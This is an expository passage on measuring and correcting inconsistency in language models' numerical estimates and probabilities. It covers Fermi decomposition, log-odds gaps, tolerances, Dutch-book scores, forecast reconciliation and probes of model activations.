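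Their conditions for success match the algebra: the target must be hard to estimate, the parts must be easier, and the errors in the parts must not all point in the same direction. Wheat met these conditions, but Argentine immigration did not, because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total. The middle half of the immigration estimates spanned 1.0 order of magnitude for direct answers and 2.1 for decomposed ones. In a reanalysis of an earlier study, MacGregor and Armstrong likewise found that decomposition cut the typical error factor from 99 to 3.0 for six large and uncertain quantities but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller and more familiar ones.

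The number of digits is a crude criterion because it depends on the unit. The distance from New York to San Francisco has four digits in miles and nine in inches. MacGregor and Armstrong acknowledge this and suggest also asking people how uncertain they are.

Both experiments tested accuracy rather than consistency, because different people answered the direct and decomposed versions. The results still suggest that the two methods can disagree widely. For car accidents, the average error factor was 93 with one method and 1.9 with the other, so the two groups' answers differed by a factor of at least about 50 on average. The decomposed groups also used formulas that researchers had written. In a side test by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 people who devised their own breakdowns did somewhat worse than 11 who received one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

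### A Fermi benchmark from 2021

Kalyan and colleagues tested both methods on T5, an early language model that they trained further on Fermi questions. The model either gave a number or wrote a short program containing sub-questions, values and arithmetic, which software then ran. Their scale deducted a third of a point for each order of magnitude of error. When the prompt contained all the relevant facts, the programs scored 0.36 and the direct answers 0.18. Without the facts, the direct answers scored 0.21, just below the 0.22 that answering 1,000 to every question would have scored, and the programs scored 0.03. Most of the programs ran, so their 0.03 came mainly from bad formulas and values.

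An accurate final number is weak evidence that the derivation is sound. In one program, the model estimated how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment by multiplying 10,000 people in the air by "10 stations in Europe". The result, 100,000, was close to the reference answer of about 85,000 and scored 0.98.

These results are only of historical interest, and they compare the average accuracy of the two routes, not the gap between them on each question. There also seem to be no tests of that gap for current models on real-world quantities. *Shared Item-Level Error*, a 2026 study of small open-weight models, comes closest. It found that multiplying the factors the models listed increased the error by 0.54 orders of magnitude, but the models did not estimate each factor in a separate session.

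### Direct and decomposed probabilities in current models

The closest test on current models is Potash's October 2026 preprint on the law of total probability, although its answers are probabilities and not amounts. The decomposed answer is

D = P(z₁) · P(X | z₁) + … + P(z_K) · P(X | z_K),

where X is an event and z₁ to z_K are the possible hidden causes or states. This is a weighted average, so if the weights sum to 1, D must lie between the lowest and highest of the conditional probabilities. A product of Fermi factors has no such limits, and its errors can be far larger.

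In one item, news sources with different track records report on whether a textile plant will close. The hidden state is whether one newspaper is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258, and the plant's probability of closing is 0.114 if the paper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability of closing is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The models estimated each of these probabilities in a separate session, for a total of 1 + 2K sessions per item.

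Some items stated all the necessary rates and were essentially calculations. Others used only words such as "usually", so the models had to decide what numbers they implied. Because Potash generated the items from known probabilities, he could measure the accuracy of both routes as well as the gap between them.

He measured the gap in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

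r = log-odds of the direct answer − log-odds of D.

A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but fewer near 0% or 100%.

A model can show a gap on a given item because its judgments conflict or because its answers shift with the wording. To separate the two, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Gaps of +0.5, −0.4 and −0.1 average zero and suggest noise, while gaps of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.4 suggest a lasting conflict. If r̄ is an item's average gap over the three wordings, the formulas are

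noise² = average over items of the variance of r between wordings

persistent gap² = average over items of r̄² − noise²/3.

The last term is needed because averaging three wordings leaves a third of the noise variance in r̄². Without it, a model with unstable answers but no persistent gap would appear to have one. If the difference is negative, Potash sets the persistent gap to zero. Results in the table are in log-odds unless marked otherwise.

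| Model | Mean gap | Mean gap (percentage points) | Rewording noise | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 7,200 |
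| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but much more of Gemini's remains after the correction. Averaging over several wordings would therefore reduce GLM's gaps more than Gemini's. DeepSeek's persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but far off on a few, and the formula squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. The persistent gaps are estimated from only 83 comparisons per model, so the intervals are wide.

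Most of the persistent gaps varied in size and direction from item to item, so subtracting a constant from a model's answers would not remove them. The gaps were close to zero on the simpler items that stated every rate. They were largest on verbal items where the event required several linked claims to be true, averaging 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

Longer reasoning did not go with smaller gaps. The two models with the smallest mean gaps used the fewest tokens, but the models also differ in training and ran at different effort settings. Comparing different wordings of the same question given to the same model is more convincing, and the wordings that led to more reasoning did not have consistently larger or smaller gaps. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to +0.13, and all the intervals included zero.

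Items with larger gaps did have larger errors in the direct answer. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 for Haiku to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Potash notes that part of this is mechanical, because the gap can't exceed the combined error of the two answers. If the two answers' errors were independent, normally distributed and equally large on average, the rank correlation would already be about 0.37.

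That figure isn't a baseline to subtract, however, since the two routes often shared their errors. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, while its mean gap was only 0.08. Some of its correlation probably reflects differences between items instead. Items with stated rates tend to produce small gaps and small errors, and verbal items larger ones, so the gap may partly show which items were hard. (Some of the error on verbal items is also just a difference over what a word like "usually" means.)

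Whether the direct or the decomposed answer was better depended on the model. The next table shows each method's average error and how often the decomposed answer was closer to the truth, for all 130 comparisons and for those with a gap above 0.5.

| Model | Error, direct | Error, decomposed | Decomposed closer, all | Decomposed closer, large gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.34 | 0.33 | 47% | 2 of 2 |
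| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 43% | 1 of 4 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.37 | 0.44 | 40% | 38% of 16 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 47% | 50% of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 0.66 | 49% | 64% of 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 39% | 50% of 26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 44% | 28% of 32 |

When the direct and decomposed answers were far apart, Gemini's decomposed answers were usually better, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's were usually worse. DeepSeek's errors in those cases were mainly in the probabilities of the hidden states. Overall, the decomposed answer was closer than the direct one less than half the time for every model.

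It did expose one kind of mistake clearly. An item asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician put it on the slow charger. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly. That rate is too high because technicians had used the slow charger mostly for batteries from the better production line. In the other sessions, DeepSeek gave every component correctly, and these combine to the right answer, 0.605.

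## Measuring a violation and correcting the numbers

DeepSeek's direct and decomposed answers about the battery differed by 7 percentage points, while the direct and decomposed estimates of coffee consumption differed by a factor of three. A tester needs a common scale to compare violations like these and a tolerance to decide which ones matter. With a suitable scale, the tester can also score a whole set of linked answers and find the smallest change that would make them coherent.

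### Scoring one violation

For two positive answers x and y that should be equal, the main choices are

log gap = |log₁₀(x/y)|

relative difference = |x − y| / reference value.

The relative difference between two answers depends on which one is the reference. The coffee country's direct total of 12 billion litres and the 9.1 billion implied by the daily figure differ by 24% of the first number or 32% of the second. Always dividing by the larger answer removes the ambiguity, but then a tenfold gap scores 90% and a hundredfold gap 99%, which look almost alike. The log gap between the two coffee totals is 0.12 whichever one is the reference, and tenfold and hundredfold gaps score 1 and 2. Relative differences are easier to read when gaps are small. Testers need an alternative to logarithms for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as net migration.

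For a sum or a product, the tester compares the two sides of the relation. The estimates for the coffee country's parts add up to 14 billion litres, but the estimate for the whole is 12 billion, a log gap of 0.07. Keeping the sign of each gap is useful because gaps that mostly have the same sign suggest bias rather than random error.

An order check can use the same scale. If a series that should never fall drops from one answer to the next, the score is the drop in the base-10 logarithm, and otherwise it is zero. A drop from 9,000 Everest climbers to 8,000 scores 0.05 and one from 80,000 to 8,000 scores 1, whereas the rank correlation gave both series the same score.

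Probabilities need a different scale. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two events, exactly one of which must happen. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.10, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.90, so a score based on plain differences is the same for both pairs. But if one event has a probability of 0.89, the other must have 0.11, eleven times the stated 0.01. On the log-odds scale that Potash used, the gap is 0.4 for the first pair and 2.5 for the second.

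### Setting a tolerance

Two answers may not conflict if rounding can explain the gap between them. How much it can explain depends on the leading digit. An answer of "1 billion", rounded to one significant figure, could stand for anything up to 1.5 billion, which is 0.18 orders of magnitude higher. "9 billion" could only stand for a value between 8.5 and 9.5 billion, a difference of at most 0.025 orders of magnitude. Rounding to two significant figures never shifts an answer by more than about 0.02 orders of magnitude.

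Repeated sampling shows whether a gap is larger than the model's random variation. If the tester asks each of two questions n times, and the logarithms of the answers have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of

√((s₁² + s₂²)/n).

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.1. With five answers to each question, the standard error is 0.06, and the coffee gap of 0.12 is just within two standard errors, a common limit for what chance can explain. With 20 answers each, the standard error is 0.03, and the same gap is well outside the limit. About one check in 20 will exceed this limit by chance, so a tester who runs hundreds of them should expect some false alarms. Repeating one wording also does not capture the variation between wordings, which Potash's noise formula measures.

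A third tolerance is based on the answers' likely accuracy. If a model's estimates of a given kind have independent errors with a standard deviation of d, the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of d√2. When d is 0.3 in base-10 logs, a factor of two, the gap's standard deviation is 0.42, so even a sevenfold gap (0.85) lies within two standard deviations. If the errors have a correlation of r, the gap's standard deviation shrinks to d√(2(1 − r)), which is 0.19 when r = 0.8.

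The same gap can exceed one tolerance but not another. For example, the coffee gap of 0.12 is too large to come from rounding, but small for a model whose estimates are typically off by a factor of two.

Some thresholds are judgement calls. Paleka and colleagues note that an election model may give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next without being badly flawed. They counted a set of forecasts as inconsistent if it was at least as bad as the pair 0.5 and 0.6. One of their scores compares the violation with the random error of a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world n times and reports how often each event occurs. The standard deviation of that frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about five times as large at 50% as at 1%, so the score allows wider gaps near 50%.

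### Why a model's own intervals make a poor tolerance

A tester who doesn't know how accurate a model's estimates are could ask the model for a 99% interval around each one, but Epstein and colleagues found that such intervals contained the true value only about 65% of the time. If errors follow a bell curve centred on the interval, a correct 99% interval extends 2.58 standard deviations each way, while one that contains the true value 65% of the time extends only 0.93. The real standard deviation is therefore about 2.8 times what the model's interval implies. If the tester used these intervals to set a tolerance meant to flag 1% of pairs with independent errors, it would flag about 35% of them.

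Coverage hardly rises with the stated confidence, so the right factor for GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals is only 1.8. Multiplying every interval by 2.8 would therefore not solve the problem.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if each answer drew on only a random slice of its probability distribution. Coverage would then level off at the share of the distribution inside the slice, however high the requested confidence. If so, a tester could recover a wider interval by asking many times and combining the lowest and highest endpoints. This hypothesis fits the plateau, but the experiments did not look for such a slice inside the models. Epstein and colleagues also found that reading the probabilities GPT-4o-mini assigned to possible answers gave better intervals than asking the model for intervals. Coverage at a nominal 99% rose from 64% to 90%. Developers don't always make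 these probabilities available.

Newer models do better but are still overconfident. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) let 11 models search a collection of news articles, then asked them for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical forecasts, such as the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the true value most often, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2's least often, at 61.5%. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% for most when it was above 100,000.

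All the models tended to give relatively wider intervals when their estimates were less accurate, so a tester could use the intervals to judge which estimates are less certain. To set a tolerance from them, the tester still needs to measure how large the errors are on similar questions with known answers of similar magnitude.

### Scoring many answers at once

Counting failed pairs can make one mistake look like several. If three of the coffee country's four totals agreed and the fourth was far off, three of the six pairs would fail. Small violations can also add up unnoticed. In a chain of four quantities that should be equal, each could be 10% larger than the one before and pass a 10% tolerance, but the last would be 33% larger than the first.

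A better score for a linked set is its distance from the nearest coherent set. For answers a₁ to aₙ, this is

distance = the smallest possible value of max |aᵢ − cᵢ|,

where c₁ to cₙ can be any numbers that satisfy all the relations. In words, it is the least by which the tester could change the answers and make them coherent, counting only the largest change.

The true values are coherent, so at least one answer must be off by at least this distance. For two answers that should be equal, the distance is half the gap between them. For the four coffee totals, it is 0.09 on the log scale, which is half the widest gap.

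### Dutch books

For probabilities, the distance is also a guaranteed profit from betting. Suppose a model's stated probabilities are prices at which a bettor can buy or sell bets. A bet on an event with a stated probability of 0.6 costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. If a model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to two events of which exactly one must occur, a bettor can sell a bet on each, collect 1.10 and pay out 1.

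The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that no Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are coherent. Coherence rules out a Dutch book because, when all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that averages zero can't win in every outcome.

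Geometry shows the converse, that every incoherent set of probabilities allows a Dutch book. Each possible outcome is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every event that happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, restate de Finetti's result that the coherent sets of probabilities are exactly the weighted averages of these lists. Plotted as points, the coherent sets form a convex shape, meaning one without dents. An incoherent set lies outside this shape, so a flat plane can separate the two, and the direction perpendicular to the plane gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

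The largest guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use this result in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the stake on it, negative for a sale. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j, and 0 otherwise. If the stakes can total at most 1, the best guaranteed profit is

max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)].

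A profit guaranteed in every outcome is also guaranteed, on average, under every probability distribution over the outcomes. By the minimax theorem, the largest guaranteed profit is the same if an opponent picks the distribution first and the bettor responds. If the distribution gives the events probabilities qᵢ and the stated probabilities are pᵢ, the bettor does best by staking everything on the event with the largest difference |qᵢ − pᵢ|, and the expected profit is that difference. The opponent therefore minimizes the profit by picking the coherent set of probabilities whose largest difference from the stated ones is smallest.

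Andrews and Sarkar give an example from forecasts of a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. A model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833. A bettor buys a third of a unit on each of the two narrow ranges and sells a third of a unit on the wide one. The profit is

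(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833)/3 = 0.0111.

If the return falls between −1 and 1, one of the purchased bets pays a third and the bettor owes a third on the sold one. If it falls outside, no bet pays anything, so the bettor keeps the 0.0111 either way. The distance is also 0.0111. Raising the two narrow probabilities by that amount and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, which add up apart from rounding. Smaller changes couldn't close the gap of 0.0334.

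The argument also works for sums of amounts if each estimate is a mean. For example, contracts might pay one dollar per billion litres of coffee consumed, with the model pricing the whole at $12 and the two parts at $8 and $6. A bettor who buys the whole and sells both parts makes $2, or $0.67 per contract, whatever the true consumption is. The distance from the model's estimates to the nearest coherent set is the same number, 0.67 billion litres.

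With many events, finding the exact distance can become impractical. Dragonevskiy (2026) notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, a single-author preprint, that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. A tester can instead check small groups of linked events. The largest distance found in any group is a lower bound on the distance for the whole set.

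### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar applied this score to 15 models in a September 2026 preprint. They drew 50 trading dates from late 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 stock-days. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not its name. The next day's return could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or at 1 or above. These four ranges can be combined into 2⁴ − 2 = 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The models gave the probability of each event in a separate session.

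The study comprised 365,100 elicitations, about 95% of them with one open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar concentrated on it partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. The guaranteed profit from its estimates averaged 0.0021 per unit staked. Rounding to four decimal places, as the prompt required, can produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The profit reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, but it reached 0.01, slightly less than the profit in the worked example, on only 6.

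Incoherence ranged from 0.0021 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of almost 100. Mistral's score means that, on average, at least one of the 14 probabilities had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

Accuracy varied much less. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if not), ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, where lower is better. Most of that error is unavoidable because daily returns are hard to predict. If the scaled returns followed a standard bell curve, a forecaster who knew only that would score about 0.205. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The confidence intervals for differences in profit excluded zero for 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for differences in Brier score.

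The two rankings still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, at least on these questions. But this compares 15 models with each other, and it doesn't show that a given model's more coherent answers are its more accurate ones. Some of the models also had training data from after the forecast dates, which could have helped their accuracy.

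Questions about combinations of events increased incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about two stocks together, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit rose by 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower this score, so they also compared sets of equal size. Sets with more closely linked questions had profits higher by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

Because the method doesn't require known outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also test forecasts of one-day returns two, five and ten years ahead. Profits for these forecasts were between 0.007 and 0.008.

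### The effects of context, averaging and joint questions

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B, the only model used for these comparisons. Andrews and Sarkar added one of seven irrelevant notes from the person asking, such as a remark that the person had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from an optimistic note and from one in which the person said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. A note that pulls every answer towards 70% would make the probabilities of an event and its complement sum to more than 1.

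Adding relevant information to the prompt didn't reliably reduce incoherence either. Incoherence fell when the prompt stated how often past returns had landed in each range, but rose when the prompt told the model to do the counting itself and start from the results. Naming the company raised incoherence a little, and adding a news headline raised it more.

Averaging five answers to each question reduced incoherence only modestly, because the model gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. A tester who set a tolerance from these repeats would conclude that the model had almost no noise, even though a remark about coffee could change its answers.

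Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. Putting an event and its complement in the same prompt also reduced incoherence, but pairing less closely related events increased it. Andrews and Sarkar conclude that training models to reason about related events might make their separate answers more coherent.

As in the coffee example, the coherence of a model's answers when it is asked related questions together is weak evidence about its answers when it is asked them separately. But someone who needs a usable set of forecasts can easily get one that adds up by asking for them together. This result comes from one model and one kind of question, and other models may not do as well.

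### Correcting the coffee figures

When a system's answers don't add up, the tester can replace them with the nearest consistent set of numbers. Forecasters call this reconciliation and use it, for example, when sales forecasts for individual shops don't sum to the forecast for the region.

The coffee country's whole was 12 billion litres and its parts 8 and 6 billion, a discrepancy of 2 billion. The usual method minimises the sum of the squared changes. With equal weights, this divides the discrepancy equally among the three numbers. The whole rises by two thirds of a billion and each part falls by the same amount:

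12.67 = 7.33 + 5.33 (apart from rounding).

Equal weights make sense only if the three estimates are equally reliable. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026) describe the general method in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, in which forecasts with smaller error variance get more weight. For one sum with independent errors, each estimate absorbs a share of the discrepancy D in proportion to its error variance vᵢ:

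change in estimate i = D · vᵢ / (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

upwards for the whole and downwards for the parts in this case. If "elsewhere" has an error with twice the standard deviation of the other two, the variances are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, and "elsewhere" absorbs four sixths of the discrepancy. The table shows the corrected figures, in billions of litres, under several assumptions.

| Assumption about errors | Whole | At home | Elsewhere |
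|---|---|---|---|
| Equal in litres | 12.67 | 7.33 | 5.33 |
| Twice as large for "elsewhere" | 12.33 | 7.67 | 4.67 |
| Proportional to each estimate | 13.18 | 7.48 | 5.70 |
| None in the whole (top-down) | 12.00 | 6.86 | 5.14 |
| None in the parts (bottom-up) | 14.00 | 8.00 | 6.00 |

All five rows are coherent, and their totals range from 12 to 14 billion litres. The top-down row divides the whole in the original ratio of 8 to 6. The tester can't tell from the answers alone which row is best. It is natural to assume proportional errors for estimates that tend to be wrong by a factor, but the tester can confirm this assumption only with questions whose answers are known.

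The correction also depends on which errors tend to occur together. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) gives an example in which the forecasts are 1.5 and 5.6 for two parts and 8.7 for the whole. With equal weights, the corrected whole is 8.17. With weights that reflect the size of each error and how the errors vary together, it falls further, to 7.80, because the forecast for the whole is the least reliable of the three.

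### What correction guarantees

Correcting a sum with equal weights always reduces the total squared error, unless the numbers already add up. The coherent sets of values form a flat surface that includes the true values, and the correction moves the estimates perpendicularly onto it. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the estimates to any point on the surface, including the truth, falls by the square of the distance moved. For the coffee figures, this reduction is 3 × 0.667² = 1.33.

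Suppose the true figures are 11 billion litres in total, 6.5 billion at home and 4.5 billion elsewhere. The squared errors sum to 1 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 5.5 before the correction and 4.17 after it. But the error in the estimated total grows from 1 billion litres to 1.67 billion. The guarantee covers only the sum of squared errors across all the estimates, so someone who needs just one of the numbers might be better off without the correction.

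The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. If the true figures were 12, 7 and 5 billion and the model's answers were 120, 80 and 60 billion, the correction would give 126.7, 73.3 and 53.3 billion. This would remove less than 1% of the total squared error, because nearly all of the error comes from the three answers being too high by a similar factor, which has little effect on whether they add up.

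Probabilities have a similar guarantee. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. This holds for the Brier score and for every other continuous proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters the best expected score only if they report their real probabilities. In the stock example, moving each of the three probabilities by 0.0111 reduces the sum of their squared errors by 0.0004 in every outcome, for example from 0.5739 to 0.5735 if the return falls between 0 and 1. The correction removes a bettor's certain profit but hardly improves these forecasts.

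With unequal weights, the guarantee applies to the weighted squared error. Forecasters often choose the weights to minimise the expected error. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) explain in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* that the standard method does this only if the original forecasts are unbiased and the sizes and correlations of their errors are known. Forecasters usually estimate those sizes and correlations from past errors, and treating the estimates as exact makes the intervals around the corrected forecasts too narrow. A language model's estimates may have no record of past errors, and they would be biased if the model tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones.

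Products and ratios are harder to correct. Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025) show in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* that the nearest coherent set can be further from the truth than the original forecasts, because the surface of coherent sets is curved. If a relation only multiplies and divides, taking logarithms makes the surface flat, and the guarantee then applies to squared log errors. But this doesn't solve the problem when the same quantities must also satisfy a sum, because taking logarithms makes the sum's surface curved. For example, a country's unemployment rate may have to agree with its regional numbers of unemployed people, which involves both a ratio and a sum.

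For the Fermi estimate of coffee consumption, the direct answer was 12 billion litres and the product of the four factors was 3.9 billion. Correcting all five estimates equally on the log scale divides the direct answer by 1.25 and multiplies each factor by 1.25. Both methods then give 9.6 billion litres, but the population estimate rises from 60 to 75 million. A tester who knows the population figure is reliable should hold it fixed. The other four estimates then change by a factor of 1.32, and the total becomes 9.1 billion litres.

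Corrected figures pass the check by construction, so the tester should keep the originals as a record of how inconsistent they were. A model trained to pass the check may likewise do so without giving better estimates. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a simulated bettor and cut the bettor's profit from contradictory answers about a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100, but half of the training runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, became almost perfectly coherent but gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 on most questions, and such probabilities can easily be coherent even when they are wrong.

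## What violations reveal about how models represent quantities

Correcting a set of answers makes them coherent, but it doesn't explain why they conflicted. If a model's answer to one question puts a country's annual coffee consumption at 12 billion litres and its answer to another puts it at 9.1 billion, the model may have no single estimate. Other explanations also fit those two numbers, and distinguishing between them requires asking further questions and sometimes examining the model's internals.

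### From conflicting answers to a missing estimate

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two of the model's answers imply different values for the same quantity.
2. If the model had one estimate of that quantity, it would base both answers on it.
3. If it based both answers on one estimate, it would report that estimate accurately both times.
4. So the model has no single estimate.

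Premise 1 is false if the questions concern slightly different quantities, if one answer is a mean and the other a median, or if the software misread a number. Even if the tester has ruled these out, the other two premises can be false.

The model may have one estimate and report it with random noise, contrary to premise 3. For example, it may in effect have learned a probability distribution and draw each answer from it at random. Two answers can then be far apart even though the distribution is consistent. Premise 3 also fails if the model encodes a sound value internally but states it incorrectly, for instance by skipping a unit conversion.

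Premise 2 fails if the model has one body of knowledge but draws on different parts of it for different questions. Its annual figure might come from trade statistics in the training text, and its daily figure from articles about people's habits, so the two answers would rest on real but different information.

Finally, the model may store no value for the quantity at all and instead generate a plausible number each time someone asks.

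A formula shows why the gap alone can't decide between these explanations. Let y be the logarithm of the annual total that an answer implies, and write it as

y = m + r + w + e,

where m is the stored value, r a shift that depends on the route, w a shift that depends on the wording or format, and e random noise. The gap between two answers is

y₁ − y₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + (w₁ − w₂) + (e₁ − e₂).

The useful evidence is how a gap changes when the tester changes the questions. The gap itself gives no information about the stored value m, or even about whether m exists, because m cancels.

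| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate, noisy reports | Gaps vary in sign and average out | Repeat and reword both questions |
| One body of knowledge, different routes | Gaps persist and depend on which facts or steps a question calls for | Lead the model through the same steps each time |
| Sound internal value, badly put into words | Gaps depend on the answer format, while internal values agree | Read and alter the model's internal state |
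| No stored value | Answers follow hints and wording, and sets that are coherent within a session differ between sessions | Repeat joint elicitation with irrelevant changes |

### What further questions can settle

Repeating a question is the simplest test, but it can miss most of the variation, as it did with GPT-OSS-120B in Andrews and Sarkar's experiments. Rewording the question is more informative. Potash estimated a persistent gap of zero for Claude Opus 5.5, which fits the noise explanation, but the gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 was too large for noise to explain.

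Even a gap that averages to zero doesn't prove that the model stores a value. Potash's prompts contained the evidence for each probability, so a model could have worked out every answer from the prompt and still been right on average with both methods.

If a model's answers to two questions conflict because it handles the questions differently, having it write out the same steps for both should remove the conflict. In Bui and colleagues' currency conversions, writing out the steps removed most of the accuracy loss, at least for large models. But in Lehmann and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B gave Mount Davis a much lower height while reasoning about a comparison than when answering directly. The two heights wouldn't differ if the model had recalled and written down a single stored value both times.

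Joint elicitation does little to distinguish the four explanations, because answers within one session tend to match under all of them. The tester should compare answers across sessions. Suppose three joint sessions give 8, 12 and 20 billion litres a year, with daily figures of 22, 33 and 55 million. Each pair is coherent, but the model's estimate varies between sessions. The model could be reporting a stored estimate with a lot of noise or generating a new one each time, and this distinction matters less as the spread grows.

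So a persistent gap supports only the weaker conclusion that the two answers don't both accurately reflect a single estimate. To find out whether such an estimate exists, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer, or processing stage, as it reads a prompt.

### Numeric properties in a model's activations

Researchers usually read a model's activations with a probe, a simple statistical model trained to predict something from them. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama 2 13B for the values of six numeric properties, including birth year, population and elevation, using 1,000 well-known entities, such as people and places, for each property. They then trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations at the entity's name.

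Each layer's activations consist of 5,120 numbers, but with only seven combinations of them, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years the model gave. The best probes accounted for at least 79% of the variation in the model's answers for every property except elevation, where they reached 43%. The probes failed when Heinzerling and Inui shuffled the answers or used random activations.

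They also changed the activations to see whether the answers would change too. Llama 2 originally gave Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. As they pushed the activations further along one of the directions the probe had found, its answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968. For the population of the town of Zittau, pushing one way lowered the answer from 40,000 to 12,000, and pushing the other way raised it to 7.5 billion.

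The Zittau answers jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, roughly the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the world. The edits seem to have moved the model between numbers that are common in text instead of smoothly rescaling an estimate.

These results suggest that a model can have a value before it writes one down, since its activations already predict the answer, at least for well-known entities. But the probe was trained on the model's own answers, right or wrong, so it couldn't show that the model encodes a more accurate value than the one it gives. A stronger test of whether related answers come from a single estimate would be to shift the model's internal value for a country's annual coffee consumption, then ask for both the annual and daily figures. If both answers depend on that value, they should change by the same factor.

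A successful probe shows that activations contain enough information to predict a property, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may pick up a by-product that has no effect on the answer, combine scattered clues that the model never combines, or track a different property that correlates with the target in its training examples. Altering the activations can show that a direction affects an answer, though a large edit may push the model into a state that no normal prompt produces.

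### Logarithmic spacing of numbers

If a model spaces numbers unevenly in its activations, it might also distort estimates of different sizes by different amounts. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) examined how six models with up to 8 billion parameters arrange numbers near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They projected the activations onto a line and compared the distances between these groups. Their index, β, is the length of each tenfold step divided by the length of the one before. It is 10 on a linear scale, where the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, and 1 on a logarithmic scale, where the steps are equal.

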